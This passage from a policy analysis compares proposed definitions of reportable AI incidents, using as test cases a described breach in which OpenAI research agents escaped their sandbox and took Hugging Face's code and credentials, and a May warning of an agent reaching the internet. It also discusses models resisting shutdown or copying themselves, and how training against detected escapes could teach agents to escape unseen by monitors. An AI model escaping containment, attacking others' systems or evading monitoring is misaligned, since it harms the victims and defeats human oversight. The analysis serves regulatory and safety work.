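The legal term has kept its meaning for almost sixty years, but it has moved far from ordinary speech. The NRC explained its reasons at length, which California's emergency office did not do after the breach of Hugging Face, but the term was still misunderstood. Public Citizen headlined its press release in 2000 *21 Years Later, Government Denies Three Mile Island Accident Was Extraordinary*. A less dramatic term might have been better for everyone.

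Officials have also rarely applied the test. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), no nuclear incident has caused public damage above the first layer of insurance. By Kaplow's reasoning about rules and standards, a detailed rule is hard to justify when it is used so rarely.

### A cyber law without its key definition

Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in March 2022. It gives organisations in critical sectors 72 hours to report a "covered cyber incident" and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. The Act leaves the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to define which incidents are covered and who must report.

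CISA published a proposed rule in April 2024. Fein, Skeath and Leslie (2026), in *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*, list its four alternative criteria:

- a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability
- a serious effect on safety and resilience
- a significant disruption of operations
- a significant compromise through a third party

An incident is reportable under CISA's proposed rule if it meets any one of the criteria, even if the affected system has nothing to do with critical infrastructure. The words "substantial", "serious" and "significant" are open to interpretation, and many of the comments CISA received asked it to clarify key terms, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Eyes September Date for Final Cyber Incident Reporting Rule* (2026).

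CISA has not yet issued a final rule, and nobody has to report anything under the law until one takes effect. Infosecurity Magazine's *US* (2026) reports that CISA missed the legal deadline of October 2025 and then a target of May 2026. It also missed a September target and sent the rule to the White House budget office for review on October 1, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). The rule is expected to take effect in early 2027, according to the National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026).

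Most of the complaints concern over-reporting. Companies at CISA's town hall meetings in June warned that the proposed definition would bring the agency too many reports of little value. CISA officials repeatedly asked them for specific wording and objective criteria, which suggests that the agency also finds it hard to define what should be reported. The companies' concern is reasonable, because the proposal would cover about 316,000 organisations. If one in ten filed a single report a year, CISA would receive about 87 a day.

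*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a commentary on OpenAI's proposal for a federal law, compares "critical safety incident" with CIRCIA's unsettled term and warns of the same delay. The state AI laws avoided that delay by putting the definition in the statute. California's definition has been in effect since January 2026, although it fits that year's incidents poorly. CISA has had several years to improve its definition, but no mandatory reports have been made under it yet.

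### Differences between these industries and AI

Air accident investigators can judge a near miss because they know how aircraft crash. Two planes on a collision course will collide unless something intervenes. The Hong Kong method is harder to apply to the breach of Hugging Face. OpenAI's monitoring flagged the agents only after the main attack was over, so OpenAI had few defences left. The outcome would have been much worse if the agents had tampered with models that other companies download. But they were mainly looking for information about a scorer, and nobody knows how likely they were to do anything else. An official could avoid guessing by considering what the agents had access to instead of what they were likely to do.

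The nuclear industry also knew less about how its plants could fail than it seems in hindsight. The drafters of the 1968 test did not foresee an accident like Three Mile Island, but they could measure what a plant released. Khan points out that loss of control has no accepted measurement. Developers can count servers, stolen credentials and hours, but these numbers measure how far an agent got and are a poor measure of how dangerous it was.

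Measurement also affects who can check a rating. Radiation spreads beyond a plant's grounds, and anyone could see the explosions at Fukushima, so outsiders could argue for Level 6 within weeks. The NRC's staff could draw on data from Pennsylvania and other federal agencies as well as the plant's owner. An AI developer's logs stay inside the company unless it chooses to share them. The older industries don't always have outside investigators either. Each country rates its own nuclear events, and before Fukushima the IAEA's job was only to pass on information about them.

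Of the three fields, cybersecurity is the most like AI. Attackers keep finding new methods, harm has no standard unit like the rem, and victims usually investigate their own incidents. It is also the field where officials have not yet settled on a definition. That precedent is discouraging, although some of the delay is due to the number of organisations involved, and SB 53 applies to far fewer. Officials could still receive too many reports, because one AI company can produce an enormous number of doubtful events, such as the 9.2 million transcripts that Anthropic's automated first pass flagged.

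### What carries over

Grading can work without precise measurement as long as officials can correct the grades. Japan's first ratings were wrong, but critics could dispute them because they were public and provisional. California's yes-or-no test gives outsiders much less to dispute, particularly when the answer is no and the developer files nothing.

A near-miss category can also work without a numerical threshold, as it does in aviation. AI developers have an advantage over pilots because an agent's commands usually leave a record. It is harder to persuade companies to search those records and report what they find, and their willingness depends heavily on what happens to them after they report.

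| Label | Who applies it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Serious incident (Annex 13) | National investigators | Findings on causes, without blame |
| INES level | National authorities | A public rating |
| Covered cyber incident (CIRCIA) | The victim, at first | A report that regulators can't use as a basis for enforcement |
| Extraordinary nuclear occurrence | The NRC | Defendants lose some of their legal defences |
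| Critical safety incident (California) | The developer, at first | A report that the state may pass to other agencies |

People are more likely to fight over a label when money depends on it, which is why lawyers in Pennsylvania argued about a hypothetical child downwind of the plant. Under Illinois's AI law, reports go directly to the attorney general, who can sue the company that wrote them. Annex 13 and CIRCIA both make it safer to report, and legislators could copy those protections without solving the problems of definition or giving companies immunity. Fein and colleagues describe CIRCIA as protecting companies from enforcement based on a report's contents, so a regulator could presumably still act on evidence from elsewhere, such as the victim's own logs.

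## Proposals to redraft the definitions

Protecting companies that report is of little use while it is unclear whether an event like the breach of Hugging Face is reportable. Legislators, officials and researchers have proposed several ways to settle that, but none had become law by early December 2026. The proposals differ mainly in what would replace California's injury requirement. Two events that can be used to test them are the breach and the warning OpenAI had in late May, when an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet.

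### Removing the injury requirement

The FRONTIER Act, a bill from the U.S. House of Representatives, proposes the simplest change. It keeps California's four kinds of critical safety incident but removes the requirement of death or injury from two of them, so developers would have to report any unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights and any loss of control. They would have 72 hours to report an incident, starting when they knew enough to reasonably believe it had occurred.

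Under this bill, the breach would be reportable if agents that leave their sandbox and attack another company count as out of control, and most people would probably agree that they do. But the bill doesn't define loss of control, and OpenAI could cite the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which reserves the term for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. If reaching the internet without permission is a loss of control, OpenAI would have had to report to the government after the May warning, about six weeks before the main attack began. Under the stricter definition, it would not have had to report anything in May, and perhaps not in July either.

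The sponsors could fix this by defining loss of control, for reporting purposes only, as a frontier model acting outside its developer's limits on someone else's system without the owner's permission. The breach and the visa applications that Anthropic's agents submitted both meet that definition. Whether the May warning meets it depends on who owned the message board the agent was using, which staff could have found out from the logs.

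An early report wouldn't have stopped the attack by itself. The bill's report form is as short as California's, though officials could add to it by regulation. An Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to review each developer's report but would have no duty to act on it.

A separate part of the bill grants the power to intervene and sets a much higher standard for using it. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model, even one used only inside the company that made it, after a written finding of "imminent catastrophic risk". An order would last 45 days at first and 90 days once final, and defying it could cost $10 million a day. The bill defines the phrase as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", but a risk can be present today even if the harm is years away. Taken literally, the definition would let the Secretary suspend any model that poses a catastrophic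 risk, and "imminent" would add nothing. A court would more likely require the harm itself to be close. On that reading, the breach would be a weak case for an order, since the main attack had ended at least a week before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible.

### Asking for evidence of greater risk

SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act instead classified incidents by whether they pointed to greater danger. Senator Wiener's belief that SB 1047 would have covered the breach depends on this test. No court will apply SB 1047, but readers can check his claim by comparing the bill's wording with the facts of the breach.

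SB 1047 defined a safety incident as one that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm" in any of four ways. Two of them describe the breach quite well, and neither depends on injury or deception. The first is a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, and the second is a critical failure of technical or administrative controls.

"Demonstrably increases" is harder to satisfy. OpenAI could argue, as it could under SB 53's deception trigger, that the breach revealed a danger that already existed. A decent reply is that by July 13 the agents had code and credentials belonging to other companies, which put them in a better position to do serious damage than a week earlier. But critical harm meant mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage or something comparably grave, and it isn't obvious that the breach made harm on that scale more likely. The bill also covered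 only models that cost more than $100 million to train, so the answer would depend partly on what OpenAI's research model cost. Wiener is probably right, but less clearly than his claim suggests.

The original RAISE Act would have covered the breach more clearly. It required "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk, and an incident can be evidence of an increased risk without causing the increase. OpenAI quarantined a model and delayed its main training runs after the breach, which suggests it had learned something new about the danger. The May warning is a doubtful case under both bills, because one agent reaching the internet is weak evidence about the risk of mass casualties.

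Arnold and Llerena would base reporting on what is most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of risk. They suggest covering unexpected events, signs of advanced ability in fields such as biology and hacking, and failures of safety or security. Loss of control or deception would be enough for a report but not necessary. The breach fits all these suggestions, and the May warning fits at least one, as a security failure.

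This describes the purpose of reports very well but would be awkward as a legal trigger. A company knows what surprised its own staff but would have to guess what would surprise an official. After the first incident of a kind, it could also stop reporting similar ones on the ground that officials already understand the problem. OpenAI gave a similar reason for not disclosing the takeover of the German wiki.

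That reason is wrong because a repeat incident can be more informative than the first. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an official thinks there is a 5% chance that a company's sandboxes are badly flawed, and that an escape during a given test is ten times as likely if they are. One reported escape raises the official's estimate to about 34%, a second to 84%, and a third to 98%. A fourth would change it very little. Arnold and Llerena accept that some events will become less important to report once people understand them. They would give a regulator narrow power to adjust the list, which is safer than letting each company decide that its latest incident is no longer worth reporting.

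### Reporting near misses

GovAI's brief, written by Zaheed Kara and published on September 18, recommends extending the mandatory reporting regimes to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) offers a working definition that would do this. It defines an incident as any event that caused real-world harm, or that could have caused harm but didn't.

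The breach is not a near miss under that definition, because the agents caused harm by taking another company's private code. The May warning is a near miss, but so are many other events, because almost anything an agent does with internet access could have hurt somebody. Air accident investigators narrow the category by asking what defences remained. A statute could similarly count an event as a near miss only if a model got past at least one barrier meant to contain it. That could be checked in logs, without considering what might have happened next.

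OpenAI's own proposal would change less. In August the company asked California to amend SB 53 to cover models under training or evaluation. But SB 53 already covers unreleased models and most tests, so unless the amendments also removed the injury requirement, whether there was a breach would be as doubtful as it is now.

### California's recommendations

On September 18, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes to the law, including a definition that covers "loss-of-control incidents such as the Hugging Face attack", according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) quotes a looser phrase, "a range of loss-of-control incidents".

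Defining a term by example ensures that nobody can later argue that the example falls outside the definition, but the drafters still have to decide which features of the example matter. The attack lasted for days, hit another company, involved hundreds of agents and went unnoticed by the staff in charge. A two-hour escape by one agent that only reads public websites has almost none of these features, and a definition that gives only the example is little help to that agent's developer in deciding whether the escape qualifies.

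The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, is dated November 16. The state's Government Operations Agency prepared it with the emergency office and four outside experts. The governor's announcement, reprinted in Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), proposes expanding incident reporting but gives no wording for a new definition. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes a proposal to give developers 48 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical safety incident. The limit would be 24 hours for imminent catastrophic risks, according to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*.

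Neither the shorter deadline nor New York's 72-hour deadline would have made much difference in July, because OpenAI told the public a day after it linked its agents to the intrusion. A definition broad enough to cover the May warning would have mattered much more.

California's report also proposes letting state officials order a model shut down if there is compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The order would take effect immediately, though the developer could ask a court to block it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that would work and lift the order once the danger had passed, and the emergency office would investigate afterwards. Al Bayan adds that the state would step in only if the developer could not or would not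 act. The breach probably wouldn't have led to an order, because OpenAI acted once it knew. From July 11 to July 13, when an order could still have helped, nobody in a position to ask for one knew what was happening.

The proposal partly revives a duty that Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047, as the California Legislature passed it, would have required developers, before training a model, to be able to carry out a full shutdown. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have required them only to disclose whether they had that ability, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The new recommendations would require them to demonstrate it. Developers would prepare with their cloud providers to stop training, disable agents and restrict access, and independent testers would check that a model couldn't resist shutdown or copy itself to other servers. However, according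 to the report, models already running on outside servers would be hard to disable.

Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* objects that such proposals assume someone can recognize an imminent catastrophe. Another problem arises if "loss of control" decides both who must file a report and which models the state may switch off. A judge asked to approve a shutdown will have good reason to read the phrase narrowly, since the order could cost a company a fortune. That reading could then narrow the reporting duty too, even though a broad meaning does little harm there. Legislators could avoid this by using a different term for each purpose, such as "containment failure" for reports.

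The table applies each proposal to both events.

| Proposal | What makes an event reportable | Breach of Hugging Face | The May warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 now | Injury, catastrophe or risky deception | Unclear | No |
| SB 53 with OpenAI's amendments | Same, with clearer coverage of tests | Unclear | No |
| FRONTIER Act bill | Loss of control, undefined | Probably | Depends on the definition |
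| SB 1047 | Increased risk of critical harm | Probably | Doubtful |
| RAISE Act, before amendment | Evidence of increased risk | Yes, more securely | Doubtful |
| Arnold and Llerena | Likely to change understanding of risk | Yes | Probably |
| GovAI | Harm or a near miss | Yes | Probably |
| California's recommendations | Not yet worded | Yes, if they follow the governor's order | Not settled |

### Easy to report, hard to punish

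Arnold and Llerena argue that a law can define reportable events broadly if each report takes little work, but should use narrow categories for more onerous disclosures. A developer would spend perhaps a few hours of staff time on a short notice but could lose months of work to a shutdown order, so it makes sense to require much stronger evidence for a shutdown.

Deadlines can vary in the same way. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that SB 53 and the EU code already set different deadlines according to severity. Arnold and Llerena think only the gravest incidents need a rapid response. For events like the Hugging Face breach, they would allow more time or ask for a brief initial notice with details later. This differs considerably from California's 48 hours, though less than it seems to, because the people who most needed prompt notice in July were at Hugging Face. A law could require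 a developer to warn the victim within a day and submit a full report to the state within two weeks.

How much a company says about an incident depends on who will read its account. Other companies' lawyers have probably noticed that California's lawsuit cites what the state describes as OpenAI's own admission about losing control of its agents. The FRONTIER Act bill would let state attorneys general opt in to receive incident reports, and would also let them sue over late or missing ones.

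A safe harbour would protect a company from some of the legal consequences of reporting. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the think tank IAPS, proposes shielding developers from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. It also describes a kind of bond for a voluntary scheme, which developers would pay in advance and get back gradually as long as they report in good faith. GovAI recommends piloting safe harbours. This is sensible, because an overly generous safe harbour would let a careless company report a break-in mainly to protect itself from the victim. If the protection covered only the contents of the report, Hugging Face could still have sued using its own logs as evidence.

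### Who may change the wording

No definition drafted today will fit how AI agents behave in five years, so it matters who can revise it. Arnold and Llerena want regulators to have narrow rulemaking power over incident reports. They also want regulators to have investigative powers, because officials often don't know what to ask until something has gone wrong.

The FRONTIER Act bill would let its Under Secretary require more information in each report, but the bill's section on rulemaking includes no specific power to define "loss of control", the phrase that most needs a definition. The Under Secretary could raise the computing threshold for a frontier model but not lower it, so only Congress could make the reduction that Anthropic recommends.

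Giving the regulator discretion over the definitions also carries risks. The Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary without a Senate vote, so a White House that opposed the reporting duty could choose someone who read every term narrowly. An ambitious regulator might instead keep adding categories until the duty covered ordinary software bugs. The bill limits this discretion somewhat by requiring public notice and comment before any regulation and by applying changes to the thresholds only to later obligations. Legislators could go further by writing a default definition into the statute and letting the regulator add events to it but not remove any. The duty would then apply from the start, unlike the federal cyberattack rule, which has lacked its key definition for years.

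Bastians and Herbosch would keep the existing wording of the EU's reporting duty. They want the Commission to interpret it in light of its purpose and to give companies stronger incentives to report voluntarily. Interpreting the law this way could work in the EU but would be less suitable in California, where the injury requirement leaves no room for interpretation.

### Too many reports, and reports that never come

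Judging by the available numbers, officials could probably handle the reports that a broad duty would produce, though companies often warn that it would bury them in trivia. If each of five developers reported 80 events a year, roughly the figure California alleges against OpenAI, an office would receive 400 reports a year, or about eight a week, which a few people could read carefully. The total depends on how the law counts events. Separate reports for each agent that attacked Hugging Face, for example, would have given officials no extra information. Companies may also be able to filter out minor events themselves. Anthropic sorted millions of flagged transcripts and ended up with four incidents at the severity it was looking for.

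The objection that a broad reporting duty discourages companies from looking for incidents is harder to answer. Arnold and Llerena give the example of a law that requires a report only when a risk assessment finds something, but sets no minimum standard for assessments. The easiest way to comply is to assess less. Heavy penalties can make this worse. The FRONTIER Act bill would treat each day of delay as a separate violation with a penalty of up to $1 million, so a company that reported an incident 30 days late could owe $30 million, while one that never learned of the incident would owe nothing.

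Regulation should also cover how incidents are detected. GovAI recommends specifying what data developers must preserve and requiring more reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer. Better tracing would have let Hugging Face call OpenAI directly. A minimum standard of monitoring would also help, since preserved logs are useful only if someone reads them.

The most worrying objection is that requiring developers to report every escape to the government gives them a stronger reason to train their models until the reports stop. This training can teach a model not to try to escape, but it can also teach a model to try only when nobody is watching, because developers can train only against the misbehavior they detect.

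Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents escape in 20 of every 1,000 runs and that monitors catch 16 of those escapes. After more training, agents no longer escape in 12 of those 16 runs, have learned to escape undetected in three, and are still caught in one. The four escapes that monitors missed before still happen undetected. Total escapes therefore fall from 20 to eight, seven of them undetected, while reports fall from 16 to one, a drop of 94%. An official who saw only the reports would think that the problem had almost disappeared.

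This is a reason to distrust falling incident counts. It is a weaker reason not to require reports, because the threat of lawsuits and bad publicity already puts much of the same pressure on developers to stop their models from escaping. Reports may be most valuable while models still misbehave in ways that people can notice. A report could also state how the developer discovered the incident, whether it later trained on the transcripts, and how it has tested for hidden versions of the same behavior. GovAI recommends that developers plan how to fix each failure and that someone check that they did, which would give officials an occasion to ask for these details.

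### State and federal versions

California, New York and Illinois use the same definition today. If California alone adopts a broader one, OpenAI might have to report a breach like July's to that state within 48 hours, but not to Illinois. This inconsistency would add little work for developers, because they could write one report for the broadest definition and send it to every state. The public would be affected more, because officials in different states would disagree about whether the same event was a critical safety incident.

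The FRONTIER Act would replace state rules on incident reporting, transparency and third-party audits with federal ones. This would be an improvement for the breach, because the federal reporting trigger doesn't require an injury. But the bill doesn't make its ban on state rules depend on the federal duties surviving in court. If judges struck down those duties and left the ban, there might be no American law requiring developers to report incidents. A single clause ending the ban in that case would prevent this.

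A federal definition may also come from the White House. At its first meeting in October, the Super Intelligence Force assigned Emil Michael to set up incident reporting mechanisms, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). An executive scheme would take less time to create than a statute, but a later president could also abolish it more quickly.

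If the FRONTIER Act bill lapses in January, its sponsors could reintroduce it. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin sees signs that mandatory incident reporting might win large majorities in both parties, but expects President Trump's veto to obstruct strong AI laws. By Wiblin's count, Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 250 representatives. If they all voted together, they would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. To override a veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives.

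California may move sooner. Its legislators can introduce new bills from December 7, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law", Jefferson Public Radio reports. Wiener has won a seat in Congress and pledged to introduce AI safety legislation there.
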